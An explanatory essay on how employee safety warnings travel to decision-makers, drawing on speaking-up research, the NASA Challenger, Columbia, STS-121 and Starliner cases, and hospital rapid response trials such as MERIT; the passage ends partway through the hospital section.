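# Signal-to-decision structures in AI governance: how warnings raised by staff become executive decisions

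## What has to happen between a warning and a decision

A signal-to-decision structure is the set of roles, rules and deadlines that carry a concern from the employee who raises it to someone who must decide on it. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established term. A concern here means an employee's statement that a product, model, process or decision may cause harm. It might come from a nurse who thinks a dose looks wrong, or from a tester at an AI company who doubts that a model is ready for release. Such people often see a danger before executives do because they work closest to it. They can rarely do much about it themselves, because the authority to delay a launch or withdraw a product usually sits several levels higher. Someone with that authority must decide what to do before the warning can protect anyone.

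On the way there, a concern has to pass these steps:

1. Somebody notices the problem.
2. That person speaks.
3. Somebody who can route the concern, often a line manager, hears it and passes it on.
4. It reaches a decision owner: the named person or body with the authority to act on it and the duty to decide.
5. The decision owner judges it against a threshold, the level of evidence or risk that calls for a given action.
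6. The decision owner acts, or refuses and gives a reason.
7. Somebody tells the employee the outcome.

A reasoned refusal at step six counts as success, because many concerns are mistaken or too minor to justify a delay, and no company could act on all of them. The process fails when nobody with authority ever decides whether to act on a concern.

Two conditions are easy to confuse: that staff dare to speak (step two), and that speaking leads to a decision (steps three to six). Researchers have studied the first for decades, under the name employee "voice", but they know less about the second. In *Voice is not enough*, Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues use the word "nascent" for theory about what happens to an idea after an employee voices it.

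### Daring to speak

Most work on the first condition starts from psychological safety. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson (1999) defined it as a "shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of such a team trust that their colleagues will not embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness and from cohesiveness, since members of a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree with each other.

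The idea grew out of an unexpected result. Edmondson's 1996 study, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether better-led hospital units make fewer drug errors (the figures here come from Psych Safety's digest of the paper). For six months, trained investigators counted errors in eight units at two urban teaching hospitals, using daily chart reviews, daily visits and confidential written reports. Of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists, 159 also answered a questionnaire about their unit. Error counts ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Units whose members thought highly of their nurse manager's coaching had more recorded errors (a rank correlation of .74), as did units whose members thought the unit performed well (.76).

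Edmondson's explanation was that a recorded error rate reflects both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Several findings support this. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey answers, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking nearly matched the ranking by error rate, with one unit out of place. The correlation with coaching was .79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but .31 and not significant for errors that chart review also caught. Adverse drug events that involved no human error showed no relation to the unit's leadership or climate.

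However, eight units is a small sample, and the survey's direct score for willingness to report (.55) did not meet Edmondson's threshold for significance. She also acknowledged that this kind of data cannot separate real errors from detected ones, so the study cannot show that open units are safer. A later survey of 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals gives some reason to think they are. According to HealthLeaders, nurses who felt safe admitting errors reported more of them, and the overall error rate was lower.

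A low count of concerns can therefore mean either that little is wrong or that nobody is talking, which makes it hard for anyone overseeing an organisation to interpret. Incentives can also lower the count. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report. A company-wide average does not help much either, because the hospital differences appeared between units of the same hospital. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine, in *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), that the effect occurs at the level of the small work group, typically of four to 20 people.

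For the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 work teams at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She also surveyed 135 managers outside the teams who received their work. Her main outcome was "learning behavior", which includes seeking feedback, asking for help and talking about errors. Psychological safety alone accounted for 63 percent of the variation between teams in learning behavior as members described it, and 35 percent as the outside managers rated it. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the higher one relies on the same members to report both safety and learning behavior. Teams that reported more learning behavior also received better performance ratings from the outside managers. When Edmondson included both safety and learning behavior in a statistical model of performance, safety had no significant effect of its own, which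 fits her view that safety helps performance by letting people learn. These findings are all associations within one company, and Edmondson did not test whether changing a team's level of safety would change its learning or performance.

The same paper contains an early statement of the two conditions. Edmondson proposed that people reveal errors when they believe that the team will not reject them and that it can do something useful with the information. She called the second belief team efficacy. The data supported efficacy less strongly than safety. After she controlled for safety, efficacy still predicted learning behaviour as rated by outside managers, but not as rated by the members themselves. But she measured efficacy by asking whether the team could accomplish what it set out to do, not whether an executive three levels up would listen, so the study provides little evidence about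 the later steps of the chain.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined a meta-analysis of 162 papers with a six-month study of employees. It argues that speaking up and holding back are separate behaviours rather than two ends of one scale, because the same person may raise some concerns and withhold others. The correlation between the two was only -.15, according to Psych Safety's digest of the paper. Perceived impact, the belief that speaking up is likely to change something, accounted for 67 percent of the explained variation in speaking up, compared with 28 percent for psychological safety. For holding back, safety accounted for 85 percent and impact for 11 percent. If this is right, a company that makes its staff feel safer should find them holding back less, but it may not hear many more warnings until they also expect a result.

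Two surveys also found that people cited futility more often than fear as a reason for staying silent. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, quoted in Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015), 26 percent of respondents had withheld information about problems or ideas because they thought sharing it would be futile, and 20 percent because they were afraid. Britain's medical regulator recently surveyed doctors outside the consultant and training grades, many of whom had experienced or witnessed bullying, harassment or discrimination. Among those who chose not to report incidents, 67 percent thought a report would make no difference, as the Doctors' Association UK noted in *Speaking out should not put doctors' careers at risk* (2026). Between 54 and 60 percent, depending on the type of post, feared consequences, so many evidently held both beliefs.

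England's National Health Service measures both conditions in its staff survey, which more than 766,000 workers took in 2025, according to Pharmacy Business' *Attack on NHS staff hits a three-year high, says survey*. Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* reports that about 60 percent felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and about 48 percent were confident that their organisation would address the concern. Both figures had fallen by roughly two percentage points in a year.

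### What staff hold back, and how managers hear the rest

Fear is too strong a word for some of what keeps people quiet. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs about speaking up that employees take for granted, beginning with interviews in a large corporation. They found that reluctance sometimes feels less like intense fear than like "a sense of inappropriateness", in a phrase that Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes. They identified five unspoken rules, which Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as "voice"* sets out with sample thoughts:

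- Whoever built a process will take offence if others suggest changes to it.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Raising a problem with the boss in front of more senior people makes the boss look bad.
- Nobody should surprise the boss with a problem in front of the group.
- Speaking up harms a career.

The second and third rules are especially damaging to safety warnings. Early signs of danger rarely come with solid data, and if a boss won't pass on a concern, staff can only take it further by going around the boss.

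Formal reporting channels can reinforce the demand for proof. For *Making soft intelligence hard*, Martin, Aveling and colleagues (2018) interviewed 165 people at three academic hospitals in two countries. Senior leaders said they welcomed concerns of every kind, and all the hospitals had ways to report them. But leaders usually responded to a worry by asking for an incident report, which started a process for establishing facts and, often, responsibility. Staff who had only a suspicion about a colleague did not want to start that process. One doctor recalled an afternoon in clinic as a trainee when they and another trainee each noticed that the senior physician smelt of alcohol. The two spent about three days asking each other what to do before they went to their programme director. Some managers separated gathering concerns from acting on them, so that staff could mention something without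 triggering an investigation. The drawback is that when nobody is committed to acting on a concern, it can easily go no further.

When employees do speak up, what they say affects how managers judge them. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) distinguished challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. *Upward Communication*, from the Institute for Public Relations, describes his three studies. In the first, which drew on 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors, people who spoke up in challenging ways received lower performance ratings. That result alone could mean that weak performers complain more, so Burris asked 45 business students and professionals to act as managers and read about an employee who used either challenging or supportive voice. They rated the challengers as less loyal, more threatening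 and worse at their jobs, and were less inclined to adopt their ideas. In the third study, 51 four-person teams of undergraduates planned supplies for a bookstore chain, and those who used challenging voice again received lower ratings and less support for their ideas.

Student exercises differ greatly from a decision to stop a product launch, but most safety concerns are challenging voice, since they ask somebody to change a plan. The penalty Burris measured would be hard to catch as retaliation (harm to a person's job or standing because they raised a concern), because a manager who gives the lower rating may sincerely believe in it. A good relationship with the boss does not seem to solve this either. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* reports that researchers expected employees with strong ties to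 their leaders to raise more challenging messages, and the leaders to receive them better, but found that neither was true.

An idea that is rejected at first may still be adopted later. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed one healthcare team for 31 months and recorded 208 ideas that members voiced to people with more power. Most were rejected on the spot, but 49 of the ideas that seemed to have failed were later implemented because other team members remembered them and raised them again, sometimes after the original speaker had left. This finding is less encouraging for a warning about a release due next week than for a suggestion about clinic routines, because the warning can't wait for allies to revive it.

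### The arithmetic of the chain

The steps after an employee speaks up deserve as much attention as the willingness to speak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that somebody notices every danger and speaks up with probability 0.5, that one spoken concern in five reaches a decision owner, and that the decision owner always acts on a real danger. If the steps are independent, the chance that a danger leads to action is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

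| Chance that the employee speaks | Chance that the concern reaches a decision owner | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

A training programme that raised willingness to speak from 0.5 to 0.9 would be a great success, but 82 in 100 dangers would still lead to nothing. Raising the chance of arrival to 0.9 instead, while half the staff stay silent, would cut that to 55 in 100. A small improvement to one step raises the overall chance by that improvement multiplied by the chances of all the other steps, so the same improvement helps most at the weakest step. With the starting numbers above, adding 0.1 to the chance of speaking raises the overall chance by 0.02, while adding 0.1 to the chance of arrival raises it by 0.05.

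The case for fixing the route that warnings take is stronger when several people see the same danger. If three employees notice it and each independently has a 0.5 chance of speaking up, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. If all three report to one manager who passes on one problem in five, the chance of action is only 0.175. Raising each employee's chance of speaking up to 0.9 increases the chance of action only to 0.20.

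The steps between a warning and a decision are not independent. Multiplying their probabilities still works if each one is the chance that a concern passes a step given that it passed the earlier ones, but a company cannot change one probability and expect the others to stay the same. Staff who see concerns ignored stop raising them. Satterstrom and colleagues note that frontline healthcare workers whose ideas go unheard are more prone to burnout and less likely to take part in later efforts at change, though they do not quantify the effect. The National Guardian's Office, which is responsible for speaking up in the English health service, warned in *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) of "a culture of silence" if workers lose trust that speaking up leads to action.

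Suppose (again an invention) that under the programme that raised willingness to 0.9, anyone whose concern goes nowhere becomes half as willing to speak the next time. In the first round, 72 employees in every 100 speak and see no result. Their willingness drops to 0.45, the other 28 stay at 0.9, and the average falls to about 0.58. The chance of action is then back to about 0.12, close to where it stood before the programme began. This dependence of willingness on results can also work in a company's favour. In the six-month study by Sherf and colleagues, perceived impact predicted later voice, but not the reverse. So if employees can see that concerns reach somebody who decides, more of them should speak, and the simple product understates the benefit of repairing the route.

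### Six elements of a structure

Six elements describe how an organisation handles a warning from the time someone raises it until someone decides what to do about it. They apply to hospitals, space agencies and frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models).

The escalation path is the ordered list of people or bodies who receive a concern if nobody settles it lower down. If staff can raise a concern only with their line manager, the path depends on the person Burris's results give most reason to doubt. A second way to raise concerns helps only if staff can use it without feeling that they have broken the rule against going around the boss.

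The path should end with a decision owner, who has both the authority and the duty to rule on the concern. This excludes committees that can only advise and executives who may look at a concern but don't have to rule on it.

The threshold sets the level of evidence or risk at which the owner must take a given action. Choosing one means trading false alarms against missed dangers, and hospitals have run trials of fixed criteria for calling help to a patient who is getting worse. AI has fewer precedents to draw on. Elham Tabassi of the US standards agency NIST told the National Academies workshops that the agency's AI risk framework recommends no safety thresholds, because methods of assessing and reducing risk vary so much. Diana Burley of American University argued there that every organisation should have boundaries for acceptable risk before it adopts an AI tool. The hospital interviews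 by Martin and colleagues suggest that staff should not need enough evidence to justify action before anyone hears their concern. An organisation that demands proof before it will listen will lose the vague early concerns that most need investigation.

The owner must decide by a deadline that falls before the event the concern is about, such as a launch. Otherwise the event may go ahead before the owner has decided.

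The default determines whether work continues or stops while a warning awaits a decision. If work continues, an owner who never answers has in effect rejected the warning, without having to give a reason or be named as the person who rejected it. If work stops, the people who want to proceed have a strong reason to seek a quick ruling, but a mistaken or trivial concern can hold up a whole project. An organisation can reasonably choose different defaults for different risks, as long as it does so before a warning is raised.

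The last element is a reply to the person who raised the concern, explaining what the owner decided and why. It takes the least effort to provide and is probably the easiest to forget, since the decision has already been made by then. Without a reply, the employee cannot tell whether the owner considered the concern and decided not to act, or never received it. An employee who knows the reason can accept it, correct a misunderstanding, or take the concern to the next body on the path while there is still time.

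## NASA: engineers' objections before two shuttle losses, and the dissent process that followed

NASA, the US space agency, has lost two space shuttles in flight, each with a crew of seven. Engineers had raised the problem before each loss. Two public inquiries published the phone calls, emails and meeting transcripts, so readers can trace each concern from person to person and see where it stopped.

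### Challenger: the night before the launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Approval to fly passed up through four levels: contractors (Level IV), project managers at centres such as Marshall (Level III), the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich (Level II), and NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore (Level I). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, after its chairman) reconstructed what each level knew.

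On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (-3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and on that flight more soot had blown past the first ring than on any other. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, attributed this to the cold. At ignition the joint flexes, and the first ring has a fraction of a second to press into the gap. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly, which he compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring sealed too late, the second might not seal at all.

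Thiokol first raised this with Marshall's managers in a call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of shuttle projects there, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only some questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed to the commission that it was his decision not to take the matter up to Aldrich's level. So three hours before the evening's better-known argument, the concern already had no route to the people who would decide on the launch.

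The second call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Somebody on the line pointed out that a flight at 75°F (24°C) had also left soot behind the first ring. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get the data they needed to do so. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that the new rule might delay the launch until April.

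Mulloy's argument had some merit, because 53°F was only the lowest temperature Thiokol had experience with, and nobody had seen a seal fail there. He could also cite tests in which an O-ring worked at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. Nobody had set a threshold for joint temperature in advance, so the two sides had to argue about where to set it during the countdown.

At about 10:30 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line, but the private discussion lasted about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. The senior manager present, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management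 hat". Four managers then decided among themselves. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after.

When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. All the sites had muted their lines, so the NASA participants had not heard the discussion in Utah. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. The NASA managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on in an advisory capacity.

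Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof was reversed that evening. Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready. This time, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held during the launch, so a proof that cold seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. The engineers were describing a higher risk and could not have proved that night that failure was certain. Under the usual rule, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

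Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that he considered the O-ring concern a level III matter that had been resolved at that level. At 5 a.m., he and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it. Lucas was outside the launch chain and told nobody else. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objection before the launch.

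The Rogers Commission judged it "highly unlikely" that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. That may be right, but they testified after seven people had died, and another exchange that morning gives some reason for doubt. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad, and at 9 a.m. one of its executives told Aldrich that Rockwell could not assure him it was safe to fly. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division had meant this as a no, but Aldrich took it as a reservation about a small risk and went ahead. The commission found Rockwell's wording ambiguous and also criticised NASA for again appearing to want proof of danger. Ice did not cause the accident. Rockwell's concern did reach a decision owner, but it had little effect because Rockwell did not present it as a recommendation he had to accept or reject.

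After O-rings were damaged on a flight in 1985, a formal constraint barred further launches until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and no rule required Mulloy to tell them.

### Columbia: three requests for a picture

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 80 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Analysts spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. They had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, according to the inquiry's account of the first days, which Spaceflight Now republished. The obvious remedy was to ask the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation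 Board, or CAIB, counted three separate requests:

| Day of flight | Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, head of the group that studied launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager | Hale telephoned a Defense Department representative on day 7 |
| 6 | Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration | Austin telephoned a military support office the same day |
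| 6 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack replied on day 7 that the programme was not asking for images |

Linda Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. When Austin told her about the calls on the morning of day 7, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers who were analysing the strike. A NASA liaison officer cancelled Hale's request at 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of Hale making it.

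By the board's account, Ham had considered only whether anyone with the right standing had asked for the pictures, not whether the engineers needed them. She later said that she did not know the engineers wanted them. Rocha had sent his request up through the engineering department because the team had so little contact with the mission's managers, and there it looked like something the engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed. The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of their own request, though the board found that it was not meant as one. The board also found that no mission manager appeared to "own" the team's work.

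A contractor's manager had told the team members that only a "mandatory" need would count, so they then tried to work out whether theirs qualified. When the board asked what the word meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they wanted for finding out how bad it was. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove danger before managers would act.

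In an email, Rocha called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and recalled the NASA safety posters that told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Other team members told investigators that they had feared ridicule, so a lack of psychological safety was part of the problem. But three people had already asked for images by then, and greater courage would have helped only if the request had then reached somebody who had to answer it.

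By day 9 the engineers had finished most of their analysis. They had used a computer model designed for much smaller debris. The board estimated that the foam was about 400 times the size of the pieces in the model's test data. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers judged that it was overestimating the damage, as it had in tests, and concluded that they had found no threat to the flight, but they stressed how uncertain this was. So many colleagues came to the 7 a.m. briefing that people lined the hallway. An hour later a manager summarised the work aloud for Ham's team, without the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question about it, and the official minutes left out the foam strike.

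Three days later a manager asked Rocha and several others whether they agreed that the shuttle was safe to land. All of them said yes, although most of the engineers still wanted the pictures. Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly and Thompson had told their managers not to launch, in a meeting called to discuss that question, and the managers overruled them. At Columbia, nobody was telling Ham that the crew was in danger. The engineers had asked for pictures to find out whether it was, but their request never got through. A right of appeal might have helped Boisjoly, since he knew what the decision was and who had made it, but Rocha's team first needed someone with a duty to rule on their request.

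Mission notes record Ham's view that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". At the board's request, NASA later examined whether this was true. Repairing the wing in orbit would have been very risky. But by working around the clock, NASA might have launched the shuttle Atlantis by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of supplies to clean their air. This rescue plan assumed that Atlantis could be prepared without problems and that managers knew of the damage before day 7. Only the first of the three requests left much time to meet that deadline, and Hale did not act on it until day 7. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, after hot gas entered through a hole in the left wing.

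### Technical authority and the right to dissent

CAIB reported finding "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program" at NASA, where it had expected a strong safety organisation after Challenger. Safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam without challenging anything. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, had heard about the possible request for images and left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

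The board recommended that a technical authority, made up of engineers independent of the programme, be responsible for the technical requirements and every waiver of them. It would draw its budget from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA tried more than one arrangement before it settled on three lines of technical authority, for engineering, safety, and health. They run alongside the programme's management, and each leads to its own senior official at headquarters. A programme manager still runs the programme, but cannot waive a technical requirement alone, as Mulloy had done. An engineer in Lund's position also does not have to switch from an engineering role to a management role, because someone else holds the management role.

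The second reform was a formal dissenting opinion. NASA's rules for managing space-flight programmes give a member of a team three choices when a decision goes against them: agree, disagree but support the decision, or disagree and dissent. Dissent is for disagreements serious enough that the person wants higher management to review the decision. It works roughly as follows:

1. The two sides write down together the facts they agree on, their differing positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
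2. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice of it.
3. The manager at the higher level decides. The decision goes into the programme's records, and the dissenter receives a copy.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the next level, and if necessary as far as the head of NASA.

NASA's dissent process has most of the six elements of a signal-to-decision structure. Under it, Reinartz could not have kept a formal dissent at his own level, and Rocha would have had permission to appeal above his managers. The default is weaker, because the rules ask for a resolution before the decision takes effect only "whenever possible". When a programme manager and a technical authority disagree, the manager may go ahead at risk while others settle the dispute, as long as the next level of technical authority knows. For a launch, that could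 make the appeal pointless. The process also depends on someone knowing about a decision and choosing to dissent formally. It therefore fits Challenger much better than Columbia, where the engineers never learned what management had decided and eventually accepted the conclusion that the shuttle was safe.

### STS-121: objections that reached the top

The clearest test of the dissent process came in 2006, before shuttle mission STS-121. On the first flight after Columbia, a large piece of foam had again come off the tank. NASA removed the section it came from but left some smaller foam wedges, the ice-frost ramps, which could also break away. At the June review, O'Connor, who had deferred to the shuttle's managers three years earlier, recorded a "no-go". So did the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese. Both wanted the ramps redesigned first.

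Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, heard their objections and decided to launch. He argued that the foam endangered the vehicle more than the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for a rescue if an inspection in orbit found damage. He also thought a delay would leave less time for the flights remaining before the shuttle's retirement and create its own risks. O'Connor and Scolese did not contest the decision further because they accepted his argument about the crew. Discovery took off on 4 July and landed safely.

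This procedure was close to what the inquiries had called for. Two officials outside the programme opposed the launch, and Griffin, who had the authority to decide, knew of their objections beforehand and gave his reasons under his own name. The safe landing is very weak evidence that he was right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objectors put the chance of disaster at 1 in 20 and Griffin put it at 1 in 200. The shuttle would come home safely 95 percent of the time if the objectors were right and 99.5 percent of the time if Griffin was, so one safe flight hardly helps to tell which estimate was better. A recorded dissent proves that a leader knew of a risk when taking it, which makes it much harder to plead ignorance afterwards, but it does not prove that the decision was a good one.

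### Starliner: a cautious decision and an ugly summer

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. The crew docked after recovering four of them. NASA spent the summer deciding whether the two should return in Starliner, and eventually sent the capsule back empty. Another thruster failed on the way down. NASA's investigators wrote that a crew on board would have died if the one remaining backup had also failed.

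The doubters therefore prevailed on the most important decision, but NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, severely criticised how the agency reached it. The NASA administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership, which "could create a culture incompatible with human spaceflight" if left uncorrected, Scientific American reported. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the findings on culture, which draw on 66 interviews with staff from senior managers to line engineers. Crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout, but interviewees described yelling in meetings, and some thought that strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme were lobbying for the capsule instead of analysing it. One said that arguing the opposing position felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some also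 felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Boisjoly had made the same complaint in 1986, and there had since been two inquiries into NASA.

These are recollections, and the published quotations do not show how many of the 66 shared each view. Because Isaacman took over after the flight, he also had less reason to go easy on the agency's leaders than they would have had themselves. Other findings depend less on impressions. The mission management team published no agendas, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case it was the one that decided the crew's return. A right to dissent is hard to use under those conditions. NASA also did not classify the thruster failures as a mishap at the time. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that doing so promptly would have made it much clearer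 who had the authority to decide and how. Isaacman has since given the flight the agency's most serious classification and counted the delay in doing so among the agency's mistakes, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

The risk had also built up long before the summer. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk of more failures without determining the cause. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. Isaacman blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", as quoted in Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

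The schedule reflected NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts, so that it would not depend on SpaceX alone. Isaacman said that the agency had let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. Technical authority offers limited protection against that kind of pressure because it separates engineers from only one programme's budget and deadlines, and the whole agency wanted a second spacecraft, including the officials who decide final appeals. Isaacman shares that aim. When reporters asked why NASA should keep supporting Starliner, he replied that America benefits from having more than one way to reach orbit.

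## Hospitals: tested systems for calling help to a deteriorating patient

Accident inquiries can show where a warning stopped, but not how many accidents a better structure would have prevented. NASA lost only two shuttles in flight, and nobody flew the same missions under different rules. Hospitals offer better evidence because patients deteriorate on ordinary wards every day, often in front of a junior nurse who lacks the authority to change their treatment. Researchers have randomly assigned hospitals either to adopt a system for calling help or to carry on as before, and then compared what happened to the patients.

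### How a rapid response system works

Patients who collapse on a ward have often had abnormal vital signs beforehand. Traditionally, a nurse who noticed them told the patient's own doctor, who might or might not come, or tell someone more senior. A rapid response system gives the nurse a second route:

1. Staff regularly measure signs such as pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness.
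2. If a reading crosses a limit fixed in advance, any nurse may call an emergency team directly, without asking the treating doctor.
3. A team trained in critical care comes to the bedside, examines the patient and decides what to do, which may mean a move to intensive care.

Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced the first such team in 1989, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how well staff spot and report these patients. Hospitals call the team a medical emergency team, a rapid response team or an outreach service, depending on the country. Many hospitals also use an early warning score, which combines several readings into one number. The criteria for calling the team usually include staff concern, so a member of staff who is worried about a patient may call even if every reading is within its limits.

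The hospital system covers most of the six elements of a signal-to-decision structure. The hospital sets the threshold before any patient deteriorates, the team must come when called, and the nurse who called is usually there to hear what it decides. The call commits the hospital only to an examination, and if the patient turns out to be fine, the team has lost some time. The engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing were also asking for a closer look.

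### The MERIT trial

MERIT, the largest randomised test of these systems, assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to continue as usual (MERIT study investigators, 2005, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*). The trial randomised whole hospitals because a nurse could hardly be allowed to call the team for one patient but not for the patient in the next bed.

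*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*, a later analysis of the trial, reports that the investigators collected data for two months before any change, spent four months training staff in the hospitals that were getting teams, and then measured results for six months. The control hospitals agreed to run their cardiac arrest teams as before, and nobody publicised the study there. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009) reports that the 23 hospitals admitted 741,744 patients during the trial.

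The primary outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions among patients on general wards. It excluded arrests and deaths among patients with a do-not-resuscitate order. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the teams had no effect.

| Rate per 1,000 admissions | Control hospitals | Hospitals with the new team | p-value |
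|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency team calls | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.0001 |
| Primary outcome (any of the three events) | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.640 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.736 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.599 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.752 |

Staff in the hospitals with the new teams called for help almost three times as often. All the outcomes were slightly better there, but chance could easily explain the differences. The investigators concluded that the system greatly increases calls for help but does not substantially affect these outcomes.

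Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly across all 23 hospitals taken together, including the control group, between the first two months and the final six. Without the control group, an investigator comparing hospitals before and after they introduced teams might have credited the teams with the improvement. Several earlier studies made only this before-and-after comparison, and some found large benefits. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* describes one in which unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions, and another in which cardiac arrests fell by 65 percent. The teams may have produced all of that improvement, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate a team's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime.

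### Teams that don't work, or teams that nobody calls?

MERIT's result could mean that emergency teams do little for patients, or that staff did not call the teams often enough. Staff had called the team for only 30 percent of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care.

The 30 percent figure leaves out patients who met the criteria but never reached intensive care, including any whom the team treated successfully on the ward, so staff may have called more often than that overall. Doctors may already have been arranging transfers for some of the other 70 percent. Still, many patients met the criteria without anyone calling the team.

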